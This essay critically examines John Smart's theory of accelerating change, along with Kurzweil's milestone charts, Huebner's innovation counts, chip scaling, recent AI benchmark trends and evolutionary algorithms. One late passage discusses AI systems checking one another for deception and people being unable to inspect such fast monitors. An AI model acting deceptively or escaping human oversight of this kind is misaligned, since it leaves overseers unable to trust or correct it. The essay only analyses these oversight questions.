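Smart expects growth in each substrate, whether a technology or a form of life, to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as the possibilities run out. He calls the last phase *terminal differentiation*, after the way embryonic cells gradually lose the ability to become other kinds of cell.

Smart's examples start with exploding stars, which had made all the chemical elements useful for life long before life began. By his account, animals stopped producing new basic body plans about 550 million years ago, though new species kept appearing. Genes active in the human brain have changed more slowly since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. He attributes this to culture taking over as the faster way to adapt. He suspects culture is now slowing too, and cites classical music, where he thinks innovation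 declined from the late nineteenth century. That example is weak, because musicians went on to invent jazz, rock and electronic music.

When one substrate slows, the leading edge of computation moves to another. In the 2003 talk, Smart said that growth normally stops because a population runs short of resources or meets competitors of similar complexity. He thought computation escaped both limits because each new substrate needs fewer resources per computation and at first has no competitors of its own kind. Chou recorded him as saying that "computation is the only thing in the universe that doesn't slow down".

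The history of computing gives this argument some support. In his slides, Smart counted five successive hardware technologies over 110 years, with performance rising throughout. When clock rates stalled in the mid-2000s, progress did not end, because chip designers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing.

However, the series of S-curves might itself form a larger S-curve. In *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, the researcher David LePoire observes that innovation in a limited field often accelerates and then slows as the technology matures, and he asks whether global technological society will do the same. LePoire (2023) argues that no real trend continues to a singularity, using world population as the example.

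Smart agrees that the universe's finite resources impose a final limit, but disagrees about how far away it is. He places it at the physical limits of computation, and cites early estimates that civilisation might reach them within hundreds of years. LePoire's slowdown could come much sooner, perhaps before computers can improve themselves. Past successions cannot show which view is right, because people identified each successor only after it had succeeded.

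### Does energy flow measure learning?

Smart's main quantitative evidence comes from Phi, Chaisson's measure of energy flow per gram, or *energy rate density*. Smart's chapter reprints these 2001 estimates by Chaisson.

| System | Phi (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Early Earth | 75 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Modern society | 500,000 |
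| Modern engines | 100,000 to 100 million |
| Intel 8080 chip (1970s) | 10 billion |
| Pentium II chip (1990s) | 100 billion |

The Sun ranks below a houseplant because Phi measures energy per gram. The Sun gives off an enormous amount of energy, but its mass is so large that the average gram produces very little. Apart from the engines, the systems in the table run roughly in the order they first appeared, from galaxies to chips, a pattern Smart found striking.

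Comparing similar systems is a better test of whether Phi measures learning than comparing a star with a chip, which differ in almost every way.

Small mammals burn energy faster per gram than large ones. A resting mouse uses about seven times as much energy per gram as a person, which gives its whole body roughly the Phi of a human brain. Yet mice learn far more slowly than people. Between the 8080 and the Pentium II, Phi rose tenfold, while the clock rate rose more than a hundredfold and the number of transistors more than a thousandfold. Phi therefore did not reflect most of the progress in computing over those two decades.

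The result also depends on what one weighs. Chaisson's figures are for chips alone, but a chip needs a power supply, memory and cooling to work. A desktop computer that weighs 10 kilograms and draws 100 watts has a Phi of 100,000, slightly less than the brain's. Including the rest of the computer reduces the Pentium's figure by a factor of a million, whereas including the body, which the brain also needs, reduces the human figure by a factor of less than ten.

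A more defensible reading is that energy flow sets an upper limit on how fast a system can learn. In practice, every physical change to a memory uses some energy, so a system with almost no energy flow can't learn quickly. A high flow makes fast learning possible but does not ensure it.

Smart also notes that Chaisson's curve now looks almost vertical, and concludes that "some universally important transition" lies just ahead. But the horizontal axis covers the whole age of the universe, so anything that has grown in the last few thousand years would look vertical on it.

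### Too fast to follow, but not beyond understanding

In the 2003 talk, Smart briefly defined the technological singularity as "effective machine consciousness". He said the usual hypothesis combines seven ideas, including human-level AI, a sudden break in the trend, unknowability and instantaneity. In his own theory, he gives the most weight to instantaneity, meaning change too fast for unaided people to follow.

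Unlike Vinge, who thinks the result must be incomprehensible, Smart thinks people can foresee the developmental part of what follows, though not the evolutionary part. He expects machine intelligences to have limits much like ours. They could not know everything or fully predict their own inventions, and their individual forms would age and disappear. Like all complex systems, they would also have basic drives to create, adapt and sustain themselves.

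These predictions are too general to reveal much about what such machines would do. A gardener and an invading army both create, adapt and sustain, so people could not decide whether to welcome a machine just from knowing that it had these drives.

Smart expects most people to avoid being left behind by joining the machines. He imagines personal assistants, or "cybertwins", that learn their owners' habits and values, represent them in daily life and eventually connect to their brains. When the biological body died, the digital part would continue, and the person might experience this as growth. Whether that person would survive or only leave a good copy is a philosophical question that can't be settled by showing that technology learns faster.

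### Black holes and the transcension hypothesis

If STEM compression continues to the end, the most advanced computer will be as dense as physics allows. Smart calls this end point the *developmental singularity* and thinks it would resemble a black hole. To turn the Earth into a black hole, one would have to squeeze it into a ball less than two centimetres across.

Smart takes the idea of a black hole as a computer from the physicist Seth Lloyd. An ordinary computer loses time moving data between its processor and its memory. Lloyd calculated that at the density of a black hole, sending a signal across the whole machine takes about as long as changing a single bit, so the delay almost vanishes. Smart adds that time passes slowly close to a black hole, so an intelligence there could watch the rest of the universe speed by and collect the last useful information in very little of its own time.

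This last advantage requires the intelligence to hover just outside the black hole, which takes immense, continuous force. According to general relativity, a traveller who simply falls in sees only a limited stretch of the outside universe's future before being destroyed at the centre. Smart concedes that entry is irreversible and that no information could get back out. He relies on Stephen Hawking's speculation that an intelligence built from structures smaller than atoms might survive the journey.

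Smart proposes that, once inside, intelligences from many civilisations would merge over billions of years as their galaxies and black holes came together. They would compete and cooperate, then help to produce new universes. He estimates that between two and two million civilisations might meet this way in our local group of galaxies. The upper figure doubles an old estimate by Frank Drake and Carl Sagan of up to a million civilisations in the Milky Way, to include Andromeda.

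The *transcension hypothesis* holds that all advanced civilisations go inwards like this, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of anyone else. Smart predicts from it that better searches should find young civilisations whose faint radio signals stop soon after they reach their own technological singularity. He thinks none of them would deliberately broadcast to the others, because a one-way message would make the civilisations that received it more alike and reduce the variety he believes universes need.

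To Smart's credit, the prediction is testable in principle. But a civilisation that destroyed itself, or switched from radio to cables, would fall silent in the same way. An empty sky would fit the simpler explanation that few or no other civilisations exist. The hypothesis also requires nearly every civilisation to make the same choice, because a single one that preferred to expand could eventually fill a galaxy. Such uniformity seems unlikely if, as Smart holds, 95 per cent of what complex systems do is unpredictable.

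### The developmental spiral

In the 2003 talk, Smart presented a timetable he called the *developmental spiral*. It begins two million years ago with the first members of the human genus and passes through tribes, agriculture, empires and organised religion. Chou's notes give these dates for the later stages.

| Dates | Stage | What Smart expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2020 | Information Age | computers, then the internet, early robots and commercial biotechnology |
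| 2020–2050 | Symbiotic Age | conversation with computers, records of users' personalities, and limited machine autonomy in the 2040s |
| 2050–2060 | Autonomy Age | technology that supplies, repairs and directs itself |
| About 2060 | Technological singularity | self-aware AI, followed by people copying their minds into machines |

Smart divided the period since 1390 into cycles of 110 years, then 100, 90 and 80. Each cycle is ten years shorter than the last, so the lengths must reach zero. The cycles total 660 years and end in 2050, to which Smart added a decade. The date of the singularity therefore depends on where he put the first few boundaries. Moving the start back by 50 years would move the end back by 50 years. He called part of the scheme a "caricature", and it is best read that way.

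He had better evidence that some trends are predictable. In 1977 the chemist Richard Dickerson fitted a formula to the number of proteins whose three-dimensional structure scientists had worked out, which was then only 23. The formula gave 12,066 for late March 2001, and the actual number was 12,123. The forecast was remarkable, but it concerned one quantity that anyone could count, whereas the spiral is about eras, which have no natural unit.

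Most of the Information Age had already happened by 2003, so Smart's forecasts for 2020 onwards are a better test. His clearest success was predicting that people would operate machines mainly through language in the 2020s and 2030s. ChatGPT made conversation with computers commonplace soon after its release in late 2022. In 2009 he predicted more specifically that a conversational interface would be built "bottom-up" from statistics within about a decade. His date was a few years early, but this is a fair description of how large language models work.

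Smart was less accurate about how such systems would develop. He thought evolutionary computing would become commercially important between 2020 and 2040, and that such systems would come only after a long period of breeding simple assistants around the world. Instead, a few companies trained very large models, mainly by gradually adjusting the connections in one network. Smart could reply that the models are still a collective product because they learned from text that billions of people had written. Even so, the engineering was much more centralised than he expected.

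The timetable has limited machine autonomy emerging in the 2040s, but it has come early. Smart notes that people now run personal agents that act for them while they sleep. Other predictions, such as "accelerating compassion" and the decline of materialism, have no stated measure, so nobody can say whether they are on schedule.

### What Smart thinks of AI now

In January 2025, Smart (2025) expected only gradual improvements in AI over the next ten years. He wrote that researchers still had much to learn from neuroscience and genetics before anyone could build AI that truly improved itself. He thought personal AI systems would remain weak and little used for at least a decade, partly because the economics did not work.

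A year later he had changed his mind. In his 2026 essay, he declares that humanity has crossed the threshold of "recursive self-improvement in our learning machines". OpenAI's release of the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February persuaded him. According to Smart, OpenAI confirmed that a version of the model had "debugged its own training" and contributed substantially to its own design.

OpenAI's announcement supports a more modest conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Codex was accelerating its research projects, and that many of its researchers felt their jobs had changed fundamentally in two months. This was OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and it describes researchers who were still doing the work, but faster, with a powerful tool.

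It also falls short of the standard Smart set in 2009, when he wrote that technology was "not yet its own autonomous substrate" because computers still depended on people. A program that helps debug its successor has taken over part of the design work, but it can't build a chip factory or a power station. By that standard, AI in 2026 is still a joint product of the human and electronic substrates. Smart answered in 2009 that technology was only at the start of its S-curve, and the pace of improvement since then has strengthened this answer.

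He now expects control over AI to spread out, in line with the 95/5 rule. Citing Epoch AI, a research organisation, he writes that the computing power behind small, local models is growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for large centralised systems, and that local AI will be more capable than centralised AI by 2031. If both rates held for five years, the ratio of local to centralised computing power would rise about a thousandfold. But a million small models on a million laptops do not add up to one very capable model, so a lead in total computing power would not by itself make local AI more capable.

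Smart is optimistic about safety because he thinks people are domesticating AI, as they once domesticated dogs. Companies keep the systems that serve people well and retire the others. In 2009 he estimated that domesticating animals took about 5,000 breeding cycles over 10,000 years. But breeders had time to inspect each generation of dogs, which they would not have had if dogs had learned ten million times faster than their owners. Smart answers that AI systems will increasingly check one another for deception and bias, much as immune cells detect threats in the body. People would then have to trust the checking systems, which would also run too fast for them to inspect.

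## Does the historical record show accelerating change?

If Smart is right about the succession of substrates, each new stage in history should arrive sooner than the last. The best-known evidence for this is a chart in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, and the gaps between them shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

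### The law of accelerating returns

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil attributes this pattern to feedback, because an evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used those computers to design better ones.

Like Smart, Kurzweil thinks any single method follows an S-curve. In the 1950s, engineers made computers faster by shrinking vacuum tubes, until the tubes became too small to hold a vacuum. By then transistors were already selling well in portable radios, and they replaced the tubes. Kurzweil believes overall progress stays exponential because a new S-curve starts as each old one flattens.

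Kurzweil estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about a thousand times as much change as the twentieth. The arithmetic is correct, since ten doublings multiply a rate by 1,024. But the conclusion depends entirely on the doubling time, and nobody has a way to measure technical progress directly. His evidence is how long major shifts have taken.

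He measures the pace of change in two ways. For the printing press and the mobile phone, he counts the years each took to spread, about a century for the press and a few years for the phone. For early life, he counts the time between major steps. These two measures can move in opposite directions. A new phone can reach a billion people quickly because factories, shops and roads already exist, even if the next equally important invention is fifty years away.

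### How to draw a straight line from nothing

To make a milestone chart, the author chooses the important events, dates them, and plots each one as a point. The horizontal position shows how long ago the event happened, and the height shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the value by ten. On Kurzweil's chart, the points fall close to a straight line.

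The choice of events affects the gaps between them. Kurzweil plots the telephone, electricity and radio as one point, but the computer and the personal computer as two.

Uneven memory can produce the same line without any acceleration. If a town had one event a year for 10,000 years, all equally important, a local historian who knows the recent past much better than the distant past could pick five that fall on such a line.

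| Event | Years ago | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|---|
| First houses | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Town wall | 1,000 | 900 |
| Railway station | 100 | 90 |
| Sports centre | 10 | 9 |
| New bus shelter | 1 | none yet |

The pace of events never changed, but these gaps form a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes the town seem to be accelerating towards a singularity. If the historian had listed all 10,000 events, every gap would be one year and the line would be flat.

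The same thing happens with longer lists. Suppose the chance that an event makes the list is inversely proportional to its age, so that a thousand-year-old event is a tenth as likely to appear as a hundred-year-old one. The list then contains *c*/*t* events per year at age *t*, where *c* is a constant, and the typical gap is *t*/*c*. Taking logarithms gives:

log(gap) = log(*t*) − log(*c*)

This is a straight line with a slope of one, whatever the value of *c*. The gaps shrink to nothing at the moment the historian writes the list. A historian writing about the same town a thousand years earlier would have drawn the same line, which would imply a singularity in the Middle Ages.

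Change clearly did accelerate over very long periods. Early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years. Archaeologists have dug up the axes, so forgetting can't explain the apparent lack of change. But milestone charts are poor evidence about the last century or two, because people remember recent events best, and those years matter most for predicting a singularity.

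### Do independent lists settle it?

Kurzweil's defence is that many people's lists of milestones agree. He plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points still clustered around a line. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had earlier collected thirteen lists. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, these came from twelve respected sources and Modis himself.

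Agreement among the lists rules out some errors. If the line had come from Sagan's interest in astronomy, it would have vanished when Kurzweil added a museum's list. But agreement cannot rule out a bias that all the authors share, and they all lived at about the same time and knew more about recent centuries than about the Stone Age. Four historians of the imaginary town could write separately about its buildings, mayors, shops and football club, with no events in common, and all four would still get the same line.

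Old lists of milestones would be a better test. Suppose milestones are converging on 2050 and each gap is half the time remaining. In 1900 the gap would have been 75 years, so a historian writing then should have found no cluster of major events in the previous two decades. If the pattern arises because people remember recent events better, the historian would have found one. It's hard to imagine anyone in 1900 leaving out the telephone, the electric light and the motor car, which suggests memory explains at least part of the pattern.

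### Modis's case for levelling off

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, used his thirteen lists of milestones to argue that change was about to stop accelerating. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains his method. He assumed that the milestones were equally important, and measured the complexity of each as its importance divided by the time until the next one. A milestone that came 1,000 years before the next therefore scores a tenth as much as one that came 100 years before the next.

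Modis then added up the scores and fitted two curves to them, one exponential and one logistic. The logistic curve is the standard mathematical form of an S-curve, in which growth is fastest halfway to a ceiling. He preferred it, partly because it fitted well and partly for common-sense reasons. It implied that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would.

The data alone cannot easily distinguish exponential from logistic growth, because the start of a logistic curve looks exponential, as Alignment Forum's *technological forecasting* points out. A quantity that keeps doubling from 1 and one that starts out the same way but levels off at 1,000 differ by less than 2 per cent after four doublings. After ten, the first has reached 1,024 and the second only about 506. Anyone who fits a logistic curve before growth has visibly slowed is mostly guessing where it will level off.

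About twenty years later, Modis checked his forecasts in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential curve had implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The gaps between the forecast dates are seven years and then three. If each later gap were half the one before, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by 2021. The curve is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time, like von Foerster's population curve.

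The failure of that forecast is evidence against the milestone version of Kurzweil's law, but it isn't decisive, because what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgment. A supporter could count the smartphone of 2007 or the 2017 invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Modis's own forecast has the same problem. His logistic curve puts the next milestone around 2033, and he suggests it may be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Something in those four fields will very likely qualify.

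He also expects as much change in the future as in the past, according to Adler (2005) in *Entering a dark age of innovation*. This expectation follows from the symmetry of the logistic curve and the belief that the world is now at the curve's midpoint, so it is no more certain than the choice of curve.

### Huebner's count of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, reached a gloomier conclusion by counting innovations and dividing by population. For *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), he took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He reasoned that if technology had no limit, or only a very distant one, innovations per person would rise exponentially because people would have more and more earlier inventions to build on. He expected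 the number to rise, peak and fall in a bell curve if a limit was near.

He fitted this formula to yearly data from 1453 to 2003, where *r* is innovations per year per billion people, *P* is world population in billions and *t* is the year:

*r* = 15.11 × *P*<sup>0.3078</sup> × exp(−0.00001732 × [*P*<sup>0.3078</sup> × (*t* − 1832)]<sup>2</sup>)

The exponential part makes a bell curve, and the terms in *P* make the bell taller and narrower as population grows. The fitted curve peaks in 1873. By 2024 it falls below three innovations a year per billion people, which was the highest rate during the Dark Ages. Huebner concluded that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit, the point beyond which further technology is possible but not worth the cost. He forecast that it would reach 90 per cent by 2018 and 95 per cent by 2038.

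Huebner's figure of 85 per cent depends partly on his forecast of future innovation. He divided the number of innovations made so far by the total under his bell curve, which includes those predicted for coming centuries. If the rate of innovation declines more slowly than his curve does, the total will be larger and the percentage smaller.

His figures also suggest that the total number of innovations per year rose, even though the rate per person fell. The curve gives about 16 innovations per billion people in 1873, or 22 a year for a population of about 1.4 billion. Adler gives a recent rate of 7 per billion, or about 40 a year for the population of the 1990s. The annual total therefore nearly doubled, growing by about half a per cent a year, which is much slower than Kurzweil's law would suggest.

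Dividing innovations by world population can hide changes in the places where people invent things. Suppose a country of 100 million people produces 100 innovations a year, while 900 million people elsewhere produce none. A century later, the country has 200 million people and produces 300 innovations a year, while 4.8 billion people elsewhere still produce none. Innovations per person in the inventive country have risen by 50 per cent, but the world rate has fallen from 100 per billion people to 60. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, interpreted Huebner's result this way, as a fall in the share of the world's people who innovate.

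Real innovation is very uneven too. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) built a history of innovations from Wikipedia articles, using language models to record when and where each happened. They found that for much of history, one continent or a few countries produced more than half of the world's innovations.

Huebner's strongest defence is that the bias in milestone charts, which record the recent past in more detail, works against his finding of a decline. For example, the book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and removing them would make the decline per head steeper. However, historians can take decades to recognise which recent inventions mattered, which lowers the count for recent years.

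He supported his argument with the number of patents granted to US residents per head, which peaked in 1916 and later fell by about half. That decline has since reversed. In 2019 the US Patent Office granted about 167,000 patents to US residents, or about 510 per million people, compared with about 430 per million in 1916, even when the 1916 figure includes patents granted to foreigners. Patents are a weak measure of technology, since companies also file them to block competitors, but they no longer support a decline. They also give little support to an explosion, because the rate took a century to pass its old peak.

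### Smart's reply

Smart answered Huebner with newer patent figures in a 2005 review, *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World*. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports these figures as 95 per cent of the old peak, compared with 75 per cent in Huebner's data for 1999. Smart took his figures from different Patent Office tables, so the two percentages may not be based on exactly the same patents.

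He argued mainly that innovation is moving to places where historians do not look. He told Adler that progress increasingly happens "under the hood", as computers take over design, supply chains and manufacturing. Bailey gives the example of a Model T Ford and a Toyota Prius, which have very different machinery but would both be counted as cars in a list of major inventions.

Smart also accepted that some of the decline might be real. He suggested that human innovation naturally levels off as people grow richer, because once they have good housing and transport, they care more about status, entertainment and personal growth, according to a MetaFilter post, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005).

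According to Adler, Huebner replied that it made no difference whether people or machines were innovating, and that a development too small for historians to notice was probably minor. But a development can be important even if few people notice it at first. The shipping container was just a metal box that drew little attention outside the freight business at first, yet it greatly reduced the cost of world trade.

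Smart's argument is hard to test because hidden innovation could explain away any apparent slowdown. But such innovation should still produce visible results, such as cars that cost less, use less fuel or kill fewer people. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, suggested to Adler that researchers should track capabilities directly, including transport speed and the cost of computing. He said only some had followed exponential trends. The computing power used to design a car is an input, and it could grow a millionfold while the car improved only a little. Smart's reply therefore supports the idea of rapid learning inside machines better than the idea of rapid change outside them.

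### Has everyday life changed faster?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks his grandmother saw more technological progress than he has (*Singular Simplicity*, 2008). He writes that she was born in the 1880s and lived into the 1960s, and that electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power arrived during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of information technology. He says the contraceptive pill was also important but was not developing at an accelerating speed.

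Nordmann's comparison also relies on a list of milestones, but he chose them to argue against accelerating change. One reader of his article agreed with him at first, but changed their mind after trying to list what had changed since 1957. The list included pacemakers, cash machines, container shipping and satellite navigation.

Nordmann's best evidence is that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during his grandmother's lifetime. In the United States, about 100 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in 1915, about 25 in 1965 and between 5 and 6 in 2020. Progress did not accelerate between the two periods, whether measured in percentages or in lives saved. Mortality fell by about three quarters in each period, while the number of lives saved per 1,000 births dropped from 75 to about 19.

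Nordmann was less successful when he mocked the forecast that by 2020 people would communicate with computers directly from the brain as fast as they speak. The rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, but he found the forecast absurd because such communication took intense concentration. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported decoding a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, well under half the speed of normal conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but much closer to the truth than Nordmann expected.

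### What happened to chips

Computing offers the best evidence of sustained exponential progress, and that evidence does not depend on anyone's memory. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, though on two joined pieces of silicon. The number of transistors grew about 90 million times in 53 years, doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law.

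This is steady exponential growth, with no sign that the doubling time is shrinking. Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that computing power per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year by the early 2000s. If the doubling time had kept falling at that pace, it would now be about half a year and would reach zero around 2050.

Clock rates followed a different path. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a relationship that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), times the voltage squared, times the switching frequency. Halve a transistor's length and width, and its capacitance and voltage could both halve while its frequency doubled:

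½ × (½)<sup>2</sup> × 2 = ¼

Each transistor used a quarter of the power, and four times as many fitted in the same area, so the chip got no hotter. Then engineers found that they couldn't lower the voltage much further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same reduction in size leaves each transistor's power unchanged, so four times as many produce four times the heat. Manufacturers stopped raising clock rates and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

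The extra processors mainly sped up work that could be divided among them, and programs that had to run one step at a time gained much less. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their textbook *Computer Architecture*, estimate that the speed of a single processor rose by 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003, but by only about 3.5 per cent a year after 2015. Neural networks benefited more from the extra processors because they rely on enormous numbers of multiplications that can run side by side. Graphics processors, originally made for video games, suit this work very well.

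Kurzweil was right that another approach would take over, but he expected three-dimensional molecular computing, and engineers instead used many ordinary processors at once. The change is awkward for Smart's argument because raw speed, the supposed source of technology's advantage, almost stopped rising twenty years ago, and the greatest advances in machine learning came afterwards.

Nordmann adds that Moore's law held partly because chip companies adopted it as their plan and spent heavily to meet it. Such a trend can last a long time, but it provides little evidence about fields without an agreed target or where spending produces progress less reliably.

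### The newest evidence from AI

Researchers can give old and new AI systems the same tests, which avoids the memory problem. Two especially useful series are Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and the *time horizons* estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The index combines many tests into one score, using statistical estimates of how hard each test is and how capable each system is. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. METR's tasks are mostly in software.

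| System | Date | Epoch's index | METR's 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

AI progress did speed up around 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. METR found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

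There is less evidence that progress has kept speeding up since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is almost the same rate. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time. So far this looks more like a single increase in speed than continuous acceleration. The increase came around when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, and Kurzweil could fairly call that kind of training a new S-curve.

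The time horizon series has also reached the limits of its tests. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A system that succeeds at nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and harder tasks would be needed to tell the difference. Earlier values are uncertain too, because some recent horizons fell by as much as 20 per cent when METR corrected its method in March 2026.

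A system with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a person for two working days. It fails half of the test tasks that take a person that long, and those tasks have clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, unlike much of what people do at work.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Since 2024, Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line while the time horizon has grown exponentially, although both measures describe much the same systems. Neither a point on the index nor an hour of human work is a natural unit of intelligence.

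### From AI to technology as a whole

Rapid progress in one field can give a false impression of the rest. *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review in American Affairs of a book by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, describes a growing group of scientists, scholars and investors who think digital technology has given the public such an impression. Airliners cross the Atlantic no faster than the Boeing 707 did in 1960. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $10 million in 2007 to under $10,000 in 2012, far faster than Moore's law, but then took about ten years to fall to around $500, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

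How much a fast-improving field raises the average rate of improvement depends on its share of spending. Suppose every technology people pay for improves by 2 per cent a year, and then one that accounts for 1 per cent of their spending speeds up to 50 per cent a year. The average rises only to about 2.5 per cent.

Smart could reply that AI is different because it helps people invent other things, so its effect could far exceed its share of spending. If so, the effect should eventually appear outside computing, such as in how quickly battery prices fall or how many new drugs work.

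## How fast does evolution run inside a computer?

In the earliest record of his ten-million figure, a 2003 talk at Stanford, Smart applied it to evolutionary computation, in which a program breeds solutions much as nature breeds organisms. This is the most literal version of his claim, and the easiest to check because researchers can count a program's generations and time its trials.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

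Suppose a delivery company wants a short round trip through 20 towns. There are about 60 quadrillion possible trips, so a computer that measured one every microsecond would need about 1,900 years to check them all. An evolutionary algorithm checks far fewer:

1. The program creates a population of 100 random routes.
2. It evaluates each route by adding up the distances.
3. It selects the 20 shortest routes and deletes the rest.
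4. It copies the survivors with random variations, such as swapping two towns, until there are 100 routes again.
5. It repeats the last three steps, perhaps a thousand times.

By the end, the program has measured about 100,000 routes. It has probably found a short one, though it may not be the shortest.

Adding up 20 distances takes about a microsecond, so the measuring takes a tenth of a second in total. The same algorithm can search for anything that can be scored, but some scores take much longer to obtain.

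| Time to test one candidate | 100,000 tests, one at a time | 100,000 tests, 100 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One microsecond (simple simulation) | 0.1 second | 1 millisecond |
| One minute (program run) | 69 days | 17 hours |
| One day (laboratory test) | 274 years | 2.7 years |

The computer could be the same in all three rows. A processor ten times faster would shorten the simulation and probably the program run, but a bacterial culture would still take a day to grow. Testing a whole generation at once saves a lot of time, but the next generation can't begin until those results are in. A thousand generations of one-day tests therefore take at least a thousand days, however many laboratories share the work.

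### The robot that flapped

Chou's notes on the talk describe a winged model that was supposedly flying after three hours. This was almost certainly a robot from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, which Augustsson, Wolff and Nordin (2002) presented in *Creation of a Learning, Flying Robot by Means of Evolution*. New Scientist had covered the robot nine months before the talk.

*Winged robot learns to fly* (Sample, 2002) describes a robot with metre-long wings of balsa wood and plastic film. Small motors could move the wings forwards, backwards, up or down, or twist them. The robot slid up and down on two vertical rods. An elastic band held it up at the start of each test, and a detector measured how much lift it produced. A computer sent it 20 random instructions a second, each of which moved the wings slightly or did nothing. The program then paired the sequences that had produced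 the most lift, swapped instructions between them and tested the offspring.

At first the robot only twitched. Then it raised its body without flapping, by standing on its wing tips. After three hours it had developed a proper flapping stroke, in which it turned its wings through 90 degrees, raised them, twisted them flat again and pushed down.

It never flew, and Peter Bentley, an evolutionary computing expert at University College London, told Sample that its motors would never be strong enough. Either Smart exaggerated the result or Chou's notes simplified it.

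Sample contrasted the robot's few hours with the millions of years that nature took to learn to fly. But nature had to produce the wings, muscles and nerves as well as the wing stroke. The researchers supplied the wings, the motors, the list of possible movements and the decision to reward lift, so only the sequence of movements evolved. *Evolving Physically Simulated Flying Creatures for Efficient Cruising* (Shim and Kim, 2006) describes creatures whose wing shapes evolved too, but only in simulation. A fairer comparison for the robot is a fledgling, which already has working wings and, unlike the robot, ends up flying after days or weeks of practice. This comparison reduces the robot's speed advantage from a factor of billions to somewhere in the tens or hundreds.

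The robot is also a poor example of electronic speed. In three hours it could receive at most 216,000 instructions. A two-gigahertz processor completes that many clock cycles in about a tenth of a millisecond. The computer therefore spent nearly all its time waiting for the wings to move, and a faster chip would have made almost no difference.

### Lenski's bacteria

Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli* provides a good biological baseline, because he controlled the conditions and kept the ancestors. In February 1988 he started 12 populations from almost identical cells, each in its own flask with a little glucose. Every day, a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold. That takes between six and seven doublings, each counted as a generation, and the populations have now passed 80,000 generations. The team freezes samples every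 500 generations, so it can revive old bacteria and make them compete with their descendants.

The route-finding program would complete 80,000 generations in eight seconds. The bacteria needed about 33 years of growth to complete the same number, so the program is about 130 million times faster, well above even Smart's figure. But the program can learn only the order in which to visit 20 towns, however long it runs.

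The bacteria also had a much larger population. A flask holds about 500 million cells at the end of each day. By typical estimates of the mutation rate, about 200,000 of the cells produced that day carry a new mutation. The *E. coli* genome has 4.6 million letters, so about 14 million single-letter changes are possible, and one flask produces that many mutations roughly every 70 days.

After 50,000 generations, the bacteria were growing about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor. Just over half of this gain came in the first 5,000 generations, so later generations added much less to the growth rate, on average, than early ones.

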